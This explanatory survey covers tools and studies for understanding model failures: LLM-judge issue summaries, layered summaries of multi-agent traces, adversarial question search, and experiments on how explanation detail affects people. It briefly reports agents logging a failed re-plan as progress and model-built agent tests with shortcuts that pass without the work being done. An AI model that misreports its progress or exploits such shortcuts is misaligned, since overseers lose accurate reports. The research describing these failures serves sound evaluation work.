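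Agents, language models that take actions such as running code or searching the web, add another difficulty because their failures occur within a sequence of actions. An agent may correct an early error before it does harm, or the error may spoil everything that follows. The record of a run, called a trace or trajectory, lists each action and its result. Traces from coding agents often run to hundreds of lines, according to *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026).

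The final result can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes earlier work on coding agents in which many successful runs were "Lucky Passes", reached through fragile trial and error. Longer runs are known to fail more often, but a study of 9,374 trajectories by Mehtiyev and Assunção, which the paper also cites, found the opposite after accounting for task difficulty. Hard tasks presumably make runs both longer and more likely to fail. A developer who saw only that failed runs were long might limit the number of steps and make the agent worse.

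### What developers do now

For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build products such as banking chatbots and tools that turn questions into database queries. Most changed a model's behaviour by editing its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every input. After an edit, they read a handful of outputs and judged them by feel. One described sessions of an hour or two in which three developers tried about 100 queries, checked the logs and kept the prompt if the results looked good. The practitioners' test sets were often just lists of examples in a shared document. They sometimes labelled outputs by hand and calculated scores, mainly to gain confidence or persuade clients and managers, but one said human review was practical only about once a month.

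People who build multi-agent systems describe similar work. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight of them for *DiLLS*, and all eight found it mentally demanding to work out from the logs what the agents had done. Some took notes and reconstructed the agents' plan by hand. Both samples are small, and five of these eight people were PhD students, but reading is the bottleneck in both sets of accounts. This is why developers have another language model do the first reading.

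### Turning critiques into a list of issues

CLEAR, an open-source tool that Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, describe, is a typical example. It works in five steps.

1. A language model acting as a judge reads each question and answer, writes a critique and gives a score. It can do this without a reference answer.
2. A model shortens the critiques of all answers that scored less than full marks.
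3. A model reads up to 150 of these short critiques, lists the complaints that recur and merges duplicates. The result is a list of 3 to 15 issues.
4. A model matches every critique to one or more of the issues, which gives a count for each.
5. The developer opens a dashboard with the issues in order of frequency. They can filter the answers, for instance to those with high scores but logical errors, and click through to a question, its answer and the critique.

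Steps 2 to 4 take about two model calls per critique. An alternative version replaces them with an older method that clusters the critiques' sentences and uses some of those sentences as issue names. These names can be oddly specific. One issue on a list for maths problems was "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect", which the software attached to 11.2% of the answers.

The developer can also give the judge a list of criteria. On questions about technical documents, a judge with criteria found unsupported claims that it had missed with a general prompt. With the general prompt, it found answers that ended abruptly, which the criteria didn't cover.

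Yehudai and colleagues ran CLEAR on answers by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. GPT-4o, the judge, found no issue in 78.4% of the answers. The most common issues were calculation errors, in 13.2% of answers, and misunderstood problems, in 11.8%. A developer could respond to the calculation errors by giving the model a calculator. The percentages for all the issues add up to about 47%, although only 21.6% of the answers had any, because an answer can have several issues.

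Twelve AI practitioners and researchers then tried the dashboard on three prepared datasets and filled in a questionnaire. Three quarters of them said they normally inspect errors by hand. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave CLEAR an average of 4.25 for saving time, 4.25 for being better than their existing practice, and 3.83 for trust. Some found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were serious. About three quarters said they would act on the output or consider it. The study had no comparison group and no task with a measured result, so it shows that people liked the tool but not whether it helped them understand the models better.

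### Reading one run at several levels

CLEAR condenses many outputs into one list. A single run by several agents can also be long enough to need a summary, but a list of problems would lose the order of events. DiLLS, the tool that Sheng and colleagues built after their interviews, summarises a run in three layers. The top layer shows each plan the agents made, its actions, whether each action succeeded, and why the agents changed the plan. The middle layer lists the operations within one action, such as opening a web page, and briefly describes each result. The bottom layer is the original log. A developer starts at the top layer, finds where the work stalled, and reads the lower layers only for that part of the run.

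Some of this information isn't in an ordinary log. DiLLS works with systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others, and it adds prompts that make the system report its progress and its reasons for changing a plan. These reports can be wrong. In one test case, the agents had to count the questions about dogs and about owners in a table from a 2001 article. After changing their plan, they again found the article's address but not the table, and recorded this as progress. A participant in the user study noticed that the new plan had achieved no more than the old one, opened the details and concluded that the agents were ignoring what they had already learned.

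Twelve developers of multi-agent systems took part in that study. Each diagnosed two failed runs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with five agents, spending up to 20 minutes on each. They used DiLLS for one run and a plain chronological log for the other, and the researchers balanced which run went with which tool. The results favoured DiLLS:

| Measure | DiLLS | Plain log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
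| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Share of failures that all three people on a case reported | 58% | 20% |
| Share that only one of the three reported | 17% | 50% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The gain was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see while scrolling through a log.

There was no list of true failures to check the answers against, so the first row counts what people reported, including any mistakes. Higher confidence is good only if the diagnoses were right. The greater agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read the same model-written summary may all repeat its errors. Sheng and colleagues add that participants proposed fixes but did not have time to change the system and test them. It is therefore still unknown whether better summaries lead to better repairs.

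### Searching for new failures

A summary can cover only the failures that somebody has collected. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for more by generating new questions. It starts from existing benchmark questions and grows a tree in which each new question is a variation on an earlier one. "Macro" steps ask about a topic unlike those already covered, and "Micro" steps change details of an existing question, such as a name or a quantity, to see whether the tested model fails again. The model that writes the questions can run code or search the web to find the right answer.

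To decide where to grow next, ProbeLLM gives each branch $v$ under a parent $u$ the score

$$\text{UCB}(v\mid u)=\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of attempts on that branch that produced a failure, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours branches with few attempts. Suppose the parent has had 20 attempts and $\beta$ is 0.5. A branch with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. A branch with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the search tries the second branch next, despite its lower failure rate.

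ProbeLLM then groups the failures by both topic and what went wrong. A language model describes how each answer differs from the correct one, and ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. To name a group, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few typical failures and a few from the group's edge, pairing each edge case with a similar question that the model under test got right. The correct answers help keep the group's description from being too broad.

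In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on which benchmark supplied the starting questions. It got 38% to 67% wrong with AutoDetect, an earlier method. Human evaluators rated the descriptions of the failure groups 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But for the five models with published figures, the clustering left out 32% to 50% of the failures, so a developer who reads only the named groups will miss them.

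The method is limited to questions with a checkable answer, and evaluators accepted only 93.6% of its reference answers as correct. They agreed with the automatic judge every time, but the judge only compares an output with the reference, so a correct output counts as a failure if the reference is wrong. This matters more for strong models. GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on 29% of the questions, and if about 6% of all the references were wrong, they could account for up to a fifth of those failures.

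### Keeping failures as tests

The practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed often fixed one failure at a time and had no reliable way to tell whether an edit had broken something else. Lee and Kahng built a tool that saves each failure in a growing test set. It generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly, and the user marks each output as correct or incorrect. If an output is incorrect, the user explains why or picks a reason that a model suggests. The tool then generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason also applies to them, proposes a change to the prompt, and runs the new prompt on every saved example. A judge model, which sees the user's earlier labels, marks the new outputs, and the user can overrule it.

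The written reason is a hypothesis about the failure, and writing it seems worth the effort. In a simulation with rule-based users, one round of the full procedure raised accuracy from 40% to 50%. A version without the reasons or the similar inputs raised it only to 43%.

Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists, also tried the tool. They had ten minutes to write a prompt for moderating comments, once with the full tool and once with a simpler version that left them to think up all further test inputs themselves. Their test sets averaged 14 examples with the full tool and 8 with the simpler version, and 52% of the examples exposed a failure, compared with 27%. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments according to their own policy. The models' decisions matched these labels better with prompts from the full tool, with an average F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.56. The simpler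 version also lacked the suggested prompt changes, so the study doesn't show which feature helped most.

Some participants struggled to label borderline outputs as either correct or incorrect. One found the judge's labels mostly right but worried that other users might "give up on thinking for themselves and just automate it".

### How model-written summaries mislead

#### The judge's own errors

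The whole summary depends on the judge's first reading. Yehudai and colleagues warn that judges can favour answers from their own model, or answers of a certain length or style, and can overlook subtle errors. A developer can catch a false complaint fairly easily by clicking on the issue and reading the answer behind it. Overlooked errors are harder to find because CLEAR leaves out the critiques of answers with full marks when it builds its list, so a flaw the judge misses can't become an issue. The obvious safeguard is to read a random sample of the answers marked "No Issues Detected". For tasks with an answer key, such as GSM8K, a developer can also compare the judge's verdicts with the key, a check that Yehudai and colleagues do not report.

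Tests written by a model can be faulty too. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by some of the ProbeLLM researchers, extends ProbeLLM to agents. A test for an agent needs a working environment and a program that checks the result, and both can have bugs. In 1,451 attempts to build such tests, automatic checks rejected 349, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the work.

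#### One name for several causes

An issue such as "factual inaccuracies" may cover gaps in the model's knowledge, a search that returned the wrong document and faulty reasoning. Each needs a different repair, and CLEAR can't distinguish them. Using a fixed list of categories makes systems easier to compare, but it can hide the same kind of differences. One well-known list, MAST, has 14 types of failure drawn from 1,642 traces of multi-agent systems, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026).

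A broad label can hide different causes of failure. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 agent failures into eight categories and labelled 264 of them "incomplete". ProbeAgent, which groups failures by their apparent cause, placed those 264 in 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action but never carried it out, while others had done the work but stopped before saving the file. Agents that fail in the first way need a prompt to act, and the others need a reminder to save the file.

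Splitting failures this finely produces too many groups to be a useful summary. The full collection of 1,244 failures produced 565 groups, or about two failures each. Looser rules can make the groups too broad, because ProbeAgent links pairs of similar failures, and a chain of links can join failures that have little in common. When the researchers removed a rule that keeps each group tight, the 961 failures fell into only 23 groups, one of which contained 650.

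Even a precise description may name the wrong cause. ProbeAgent tests its explanations by building new tasks that keep the supposed trigger but change the setting. If an agent failed to save a report after analysing a spreadsheet, the new task might require it to query a database and save the result. Of the 119 explanations that the researchers tested, 94 had at least three new tasks. For 48 of these 94, the error did not recur in any new task. It recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks for only 20. When an error doesn't recur, it may have been peculiar to the original task, or the explanation may have been wrong. Either way, a developer who had changed the agent based on that explanation would probably have gained little.

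#### Counts that look exact

A precise figure like "13.2%" depends on the judge's prompt and on how the software merged the critiques. Yehudai and colleagues give several results for the same model, Mixtral, answering the same technical support questions from TechQA. With the general prompt, 51.9% of the answers had no issues. With specific criteria the figure was 18.5%, and with Llama 3.3 in place of GPT-4o it was 8.3%. The older clustering method lowered it to 4.5%.

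ProbeLLM searches for questions that a model will get wrong, so a 90% error rate in that search is a poor guide to how often users will encounter errors.

Comparisons that keep the judge, the prompt and the merging method fixed are safer. With one such setup, CLEAR found issues in 48.1% of Mixtral's answers to TechQA and 23.4% of those by Phi-4, a stronger model. But small changes can still be misleading. The CLEAR paper contains a second list for Mixtral on GSM8K, with the same issue names and type of prompt, but there calculation errors affect 7.4% of the answers instead of 13.2%. After a repair, a developer could easily mistake a drop of that size for success. CLEAR has a mode that keeps the list of issues fixed between runs, which removes one source of variation, but developers still need to check a reported improvement statistically and label some answers by hand.

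## Choosing how simple a summary or explanation should be

A failure summary is useful because it leaves out detail, and its designer has to decide how much. Grouping failures too finely, as ProbeAgent did, leaves too much to read, while grouping them too broadly hides important differences. Explanations of a model raise the same problem. A complete list of a spam filter's 50,000 word weights would be accurate but of little help to someone who wants to know why the filter blocked a colleague's message.

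"Simple" can mean several things. A description may be short. It may mention few features, the properties or measurements that a model takes as input. It may introduce few new ideas. "Low-contrast scenes, meaning snow, fog or glare" gives the reader a term to learn, while "snow, fog or glare" does not. Or the model may be linear, so that each feature adds a fixed amount to the output for every unit, whatever the other features are:

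$$\hat y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Here $\hat y$ is the output, $b$ is a starting value, and each weight $w_i$ is the effect of one more unit of feature $x_i$. A reader can consider the weights one at a time. In a non-linear model of apartment prices, the value of a second bathroom might depend on the number of bedrooms, so the reader must consider both together. A linear model with a thousand weights is still long, so designers often make linear models sparse, with only a few non-zero weights.

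### Limited working memory

The usual argument for simplicity is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven items. But what counts as an item depends on what the reader already knows. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. So a designer can't use Miller's number to decide how many lines or features to show. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining models of tabular data through typical examples, calls for experiments on how many examples people can use.

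Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran experiments of this kind on decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned what to recommend to each one, with food in one domain and medicines in the other. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants could not use what they already knew about diets or drugs. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them change one kind of complexity at a time.

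Each person did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to work out what the system would recommend. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. The table shows how much each kind of complexity added to the average time for a correct answer.

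| Change to the rules | Food | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new idea | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining ideas by name instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Going from one new idea to five added about 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10. New ideas and naming them had statistically significant effects in both domains. Length had a significant effect in only one domain, and repetition in neither. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found much the same pattern in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the work that tested only verification.

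People were slower when the rules defined an idea once and then referred to it by name, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to be faster. They suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. This result is a reason to write "snow, fog or glare" in a failure summary instead of inventing a category. However, the aliens' rules changed with every question, so nobody had time to get used to the names. A team that uses the same category for months would presumably stop needing to look it up.

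None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so they probably slowed down instead of making mistakes. The analysis also covered only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because it excluded those who had failed the practice questions. The results are therefore weak evidence about readers who struggle with rules. Among readers who can follow rules, a few extra seconds matter more to someone who checks hundreds of outputs a day than to an engineer who spends a week on one fault.

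The type of task affected people's speed and accuracy as much as the explanation did. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. Debugging involves many counterfactual questions, such as whether the detector would have found the sign without the snow.

Shortening an explanation can mean grouping details or leaving them out, and the two may help in different ways. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, had 99 people learn invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, people saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without help. Some explanations grouped details that led to the same conclusion, such as "water or mud" for the habitats of plants that need water. Others left out details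 that made no difference to the answer.

Grouping improved accuracy. Leaving details out had no significant effect on accuracy, but people given explanations with both changes answered faster than those given the full version or the version with grouping alone. The four groups had 15 to 44 people each, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance, so the result needs repeating. It fits the findings about aliens, because "water or mud" groups two details without giving the reader a new name to learn.

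### Telling a real pattern from noise

A simple pattern in a model's errors is also less likely to be a coincidence. Suppose a detector misses 30% of stop signs at random, and a developer has 200 photographs with 20 yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the pictures. These attributes give 40 rules with one condition, such as "snow" or "no snow", and each rule covers about 100 photographs. The chance that any of them shows an error rate of 50% or more is below one in 1,000. The same attributes give 9,120 rules with three conditions, each covering about 25 photographs, and about 160 of those will reach 50% by chance.

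Short rules are safer because there are fewer of them and each covers more examples. Statisticians and computer scientists have made this argument precise in several ways. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists work arguing that simplicity leads to more accurate inference, better predictions or more efficient learning. Jain and colleagues use a similar idea when they fit a linear separator to a model's errors, since a straight boundary separates errors more easily when they are consistent.

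The argument is strongest when the developer has no other protection against coincidence. With a large enough holdout set, the developer can test a three-condition rule directly, and most of the 160 rules that fit by chance will fail. A complicated pattern can also be real. A detector might handle snow and dusk separately but miss signs when the two occur together, and a preference for one-condition rules would hide this.

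Simple patterns also help once the model is in use, because people can learn to watch for them. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 25-person study that recommended making a model's errors less random and its decision boundary less complex, so that people could better understand how the system behaves.

### Acting on a description and refuting it

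A short description is often easier to act on: someone can photograph "bicycles partly hidden by people", for instance. But a very short label such as "factual inaccuracies" can cover faults that need different fixes, and distinguishing them sometimes takes a longer description.

Short statements can also be easier to prove wrong. "The model misses stop signs in snow" applies to every snowy photograph, so any large set of them could provide evidence against it. In the running example, 15% of photographs show snow, so a developer would need about 200 new photographs to get 30 snowy ones. The hypothesis "the model misses stop signs in snow at dusk, partly behind a bus" is harder to test. If a tenth of the snowy photographs were taken at dusk, and a tenth of those show a bus in the way, the developer would need about 20,000 new photographs to get 30 that match. Extra conditions also let people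 rescue a failed hypothesis. If the model turns out to handle snow well, a critic can claim that it fails in snow at dusk, and then that it fails in wet snow at dusk.

A short statement can still be hard to refute. For example, "The model struggles with difficult scenes" rules out almost nothing, because anyone can call a scene difficult after the model has failed on it. "The model misses a sign when snow covers more than half of its face" is longer but much easier to test. A summary should therefore cover many cases and be precise about which ones.

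### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Simplicity could also help people predict a model's outputs. How well a person can do this is called simulatability, and researchers measure it with a test. *ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure in which a person reads about the task, and possibly an explanation of the whole model, then studies examples together with the model's outputs. The person then predicts the outputs for new examples, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Some researchers now replace the person with a language model, which is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make their predictions without relying on the explanations.

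Being able to predict a model's output is different from knowing when that output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied both in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York.

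In one experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model was presented in different ways. Some people saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw a "clear" model that displayed its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other half saw a "black box" that showed only the input features and the predicted price. The two-feature and eight-feature models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers picked apartments for which their rounded predictions agreed, except for one of the unusual apartments.

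#### The first two experiments

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction $m$, and gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between the first guess and $m$ measured how well they could simulate the model. The gap between their own estimate and $m$ measured how closely they followed it.

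As expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model could simulate it best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate than people using it. People using the model were still more accurate than a comparison group without one.

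The last two apartments tested whether people could catch large mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model priced both much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its bad prediction than people who saw a black box. This difference was not significant on the two-bathroom apartment, but a later analysis that the researchers had not planned in detail found that people who saw a clear model estimated its price less accurately.

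The second experiment tested 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, because New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere. The results were almost the same. Looking at both experiments afterwards, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people with the clear eight-feature model did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating prices on ordinary apartments. Showing the weights therefore helped people simulate a small model but was little help with a larger one.

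#### Why clear models made people worse at catching mistakes

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the "weight of advice", a standard measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

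Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate and $u_2$ is the revised one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It also did not differ significantly between black-box predictions labeled "Model" and those labeled "Human Expert".

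In the third experiment, people who saw clear models were no worse at correcting the large mistakes. The researchers proposed two possible reasons. The first is what they call information overload. In the earlier experiments, the weights on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, but in the third, people had already looked at each apartment without the weights. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction on the screen, and for those who could simulate the clear model well, that guess was far too high. In the third, the number they saw was their own first estimate.

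The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated these explanations. It used only the two-feature model and removed that anchor by no longer having people guess the model's prediction. For the two unusual apartments, half of the participants also saw a message about the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the clear model again stayed closer to its bad predictions than people who saw the black-box model. With the message, everyone corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear and black-box models was no longer significant.

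The anchor therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result fits the idea that people with the clear model had failed to notice the layout. "Overload" may be too strong, since a two-feature model has few numbers to read. Distraction seems more likely, or perhaps the visible arithmetic made a bad price look justified. The experiment did not measure where people looked, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

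These results come from one linear model, one task and members of the public who had little reason to study the model closely. A developer looking for faults has more reason to do so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price, which they point out would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped the researchers work out which apartments would be unusual for the model, even though the same display distracted participants from noticing an unusual apartment.

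Later studies of other systems also found that more information can make people accept more errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, and decisions became no more accurate overall. But the kind of detail seems to matter. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single piece of AI advice with separate advice for each modality, or kind of input. People corrected wrong advice less when they received separate advice, while adding a written explanation did not measurably reduce correction and raised the odds of a right decision by about 16%.

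### When an explanation is too simple

Detail can distract people, but a shorter explanation can give them a false picture of the system. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found this with a music recommender in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is less sound when it replaces the real model with a simpler imitation, and less complete when it describes only part of the real model.

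The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, branching series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to their recommendations and read one of four versions of the explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

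| Version | Reason given for each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a chart of the whole process |
| Medium | One tree that imitated all 100 | 10 similar listeners and the system's confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Complete but unsound | One feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a chart of the whole process |

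Kulesza and colleagues found that people given the fullest version had three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, while most of those given the medium version scored near the bottom. They had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest to overwhelm people. The sound but incomplete version also led to poor understanding. One of its readers struggled to make sense of the trees and was still "trying to grasp and understand this whole thing" during the study.

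People with the complete but unsound version understood the system fairly well and were the most positive about whether reading the explanations was worth the effort, but they trusted the explanations least. One person couldn't understand why the explanations kept giving loudness as the reason. People in this group correctly believed that the explanations were inaccurate, but wrongly believed that important information was missing.

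Even a complete explanation left some false beliefs in place. All the participants had a full list of the features the recommender could use, but each assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. The chart of the whole process was unpopular, but half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

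The study had four or five people per version and no statistical tests, so it can only suggest which version is best. A researcher also asked questions after every song, which gave people a reason to keep reading, and they may stop reading without those questions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants failed an attention test placed inside the explanation, probably because they didn't read closely when the AI agreed with their first choice.

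The music study and the apartment study gave people different tasks, which may explain why their findings about detail seem to conflict. The music listeners had to explain how the system worked, and the most complete explanation helped them do it. In the apartment study, buyers had to judge one case at a time, and an explanation of the model could distract them from the case.

### The appeal of a single cause

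People may also prefer simple explanations more strongly than the evidence justifies. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. When the students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That choice is sensible if all three are equally rare, since having two rare diseases is less likely than having one.

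In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 of the 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while the other two diseases affected 610 and 620 aliens. If the diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both of the more common diseases, so the two-disease explanation is about ten times as likely. More than a third of the students still chose the single disease.

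Across all the versions, the students behaved as if a single cause started with an advantage of about four to one:

$$\text{odds of choosing one cause}\approx 4\times\frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{both other diseases})}$$

When two causes were twice as likely as one, this formula gives odds of two to one for the single cause, and 67% of the students chose that explanation. The students took the frequencies into account, but the evidence for two causes had to be about four times as strong before half of them accepted the two-cause explanation.

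The preference also seemed to affect what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens instead of reading totals, and later estimated how common each disease was. In the version where two diseases were twice as likely an explanation as one, the single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. Students who had chosen it as their explanation estimated 19% on average, compared with 8% for those who had chosen two diseases.

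A developer could make the same mistake with a snowy stop sign. Snow may be covering some signs, and the training set may also have too few winter scenes. After finding one of these causes, the developer may stop looking and remember it as more common among the errors than it was. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, only 17% of the students who also saw how many aliens had each pair of diseases chose the less likely single cause, compared with 61% of those who saw only the separate totals. Just asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one helped much less, with 46% still choosing the single cause. A failure summary might therefore help prevent this mistake by showing how many errors fit each cause and how many fit both.

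People don't always prefer simplicity, however. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, which tested 544 adults, the preference was strong when the choice was between one cause and two causes for two independent effects. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), crowdworkers compared pairs of short and long rules about topics such as traffic accidents and poisonous mushrooms. They didn't generally find the shorter rule more plausible, and on two of the four topics they favoured the longer one. People may treat extra conditions in a rule as further evidence, whereas extra causes, such as diseases, strike them as coincidences. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to how long a failure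 summary should be.

### Matching the detail to the task

The right amount of detail depends on what the reader has to do next.

| Task | What to show first |
|---|---|
| Predict what the model will do | A few features and their weights |
| Judge a single output | The case itself, with a warning if it is unusual |
| Work out how the model goes wrong | A sound and complete account of the process, with examples |
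| Test a hypothesis | One precise sentence with as few conditions as possible |
| Choose between possible causes | The number of errors that fit each cause and each combination |

To help people judge single outputs, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking them for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's internals until they ask to see them. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test the second. Similarly, for explanations of a whole system, Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting people start with a concrete example and open the more abstract account when they want it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also recommends showing detail in layers, after users felt overwhelmed by too much information at once. Some of those users felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even when they didn't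 fully understand the system, so a short first layer should state what it leaves out.

Leaving a true detail out of a simplified explanation is usually safer than adding a false one. If a spam filter uses hundreds of words, a list headed "the five most important words" is incomplete but sound. A rule such as "blocks messages that mention money" may be easier to remember, but it is unsound if the filter lets many such messages through. A developer who relies on this rule will look for the fault in the wrong place.

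When describing a slice, the developer can start with the shortest description and add a condition only if it would change the repair. Suppose the detector misses most stop signs in snow. If it misses about as many by day as at dusk, adding "at dusk" wouldn't change the repair and would make the hypothesis harder to test. If nearly all the misses are at dusk, leaving the condition out could lead the team to collect thousands of daytime photographs that the detector already handles well. The developer should make this comparison on a holdout set.

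## Building a model whose last step can be read

Listing a spam filter's five most important words simplifies the description of the filter but not the filter itself. The alternative is to build a filter that uses only five words. The list is then complete, but the filter may catch less spam.

A deep network processes an input through many layers of calculation. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) simplify only the last step and keep the rest of the network.

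### Splitting the network in two

Everything before the last layer works as a feature extractor. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$, called deep features. The last layer, or decision layer, is a linear model that gives each class $c$ a score:

$$s_c = b_c+\sum_i W_{c,i}\,f_i(x)$$

Here $W_{c,i}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a starting value. The network picks the class with the highest score.

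ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 deep features. ImageNet, the photograph collection that Wong and colleagues used, has 1,000 classes, so the decision layer contains about two million weights. This layer is dense, meaning that every class uses every feature. Wong and colleagues replace it with a sparse layer that uses the same deep features but gives most of them a weight of zero for each class. About 20 features per class are enough for good accuracy on ImageNet, so someone who asks why the network called a picture a quill has about 20 features to examine instead of 2,048.

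### Fitting the sparse layer

The method for choosing the weights is the elastic net, which statisticians developed for ordinary linear models. It is easiest to follow for a model that predicts a number $y$:

$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta+\beta_0-y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term measures error as half the average squared difference between prediction and target. $X$ contains the deep features of $N$ training examples, $\beta$ contains the weights, and $\beta_0$ is the starting value. To predict classes, Wong and colleagues use the same penalties with an error term suited to labels.

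The bracket penalises weights in two ways. $\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps weights small and tends to spread them over features that carry the same information. $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero. $\alpha$ sets the mix of the two penalties, and $\lambda$ sets their strength relative to the error. The features need a common scale first, because a feature measured in large numbers could otherwise have a big effect with a tiny weight and be penalised very little.

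With only one feature, the solution has a simple form. Let $r$ be the average product of the rescaled feature and the target, which is large when the two rise and fall together. The best weight is

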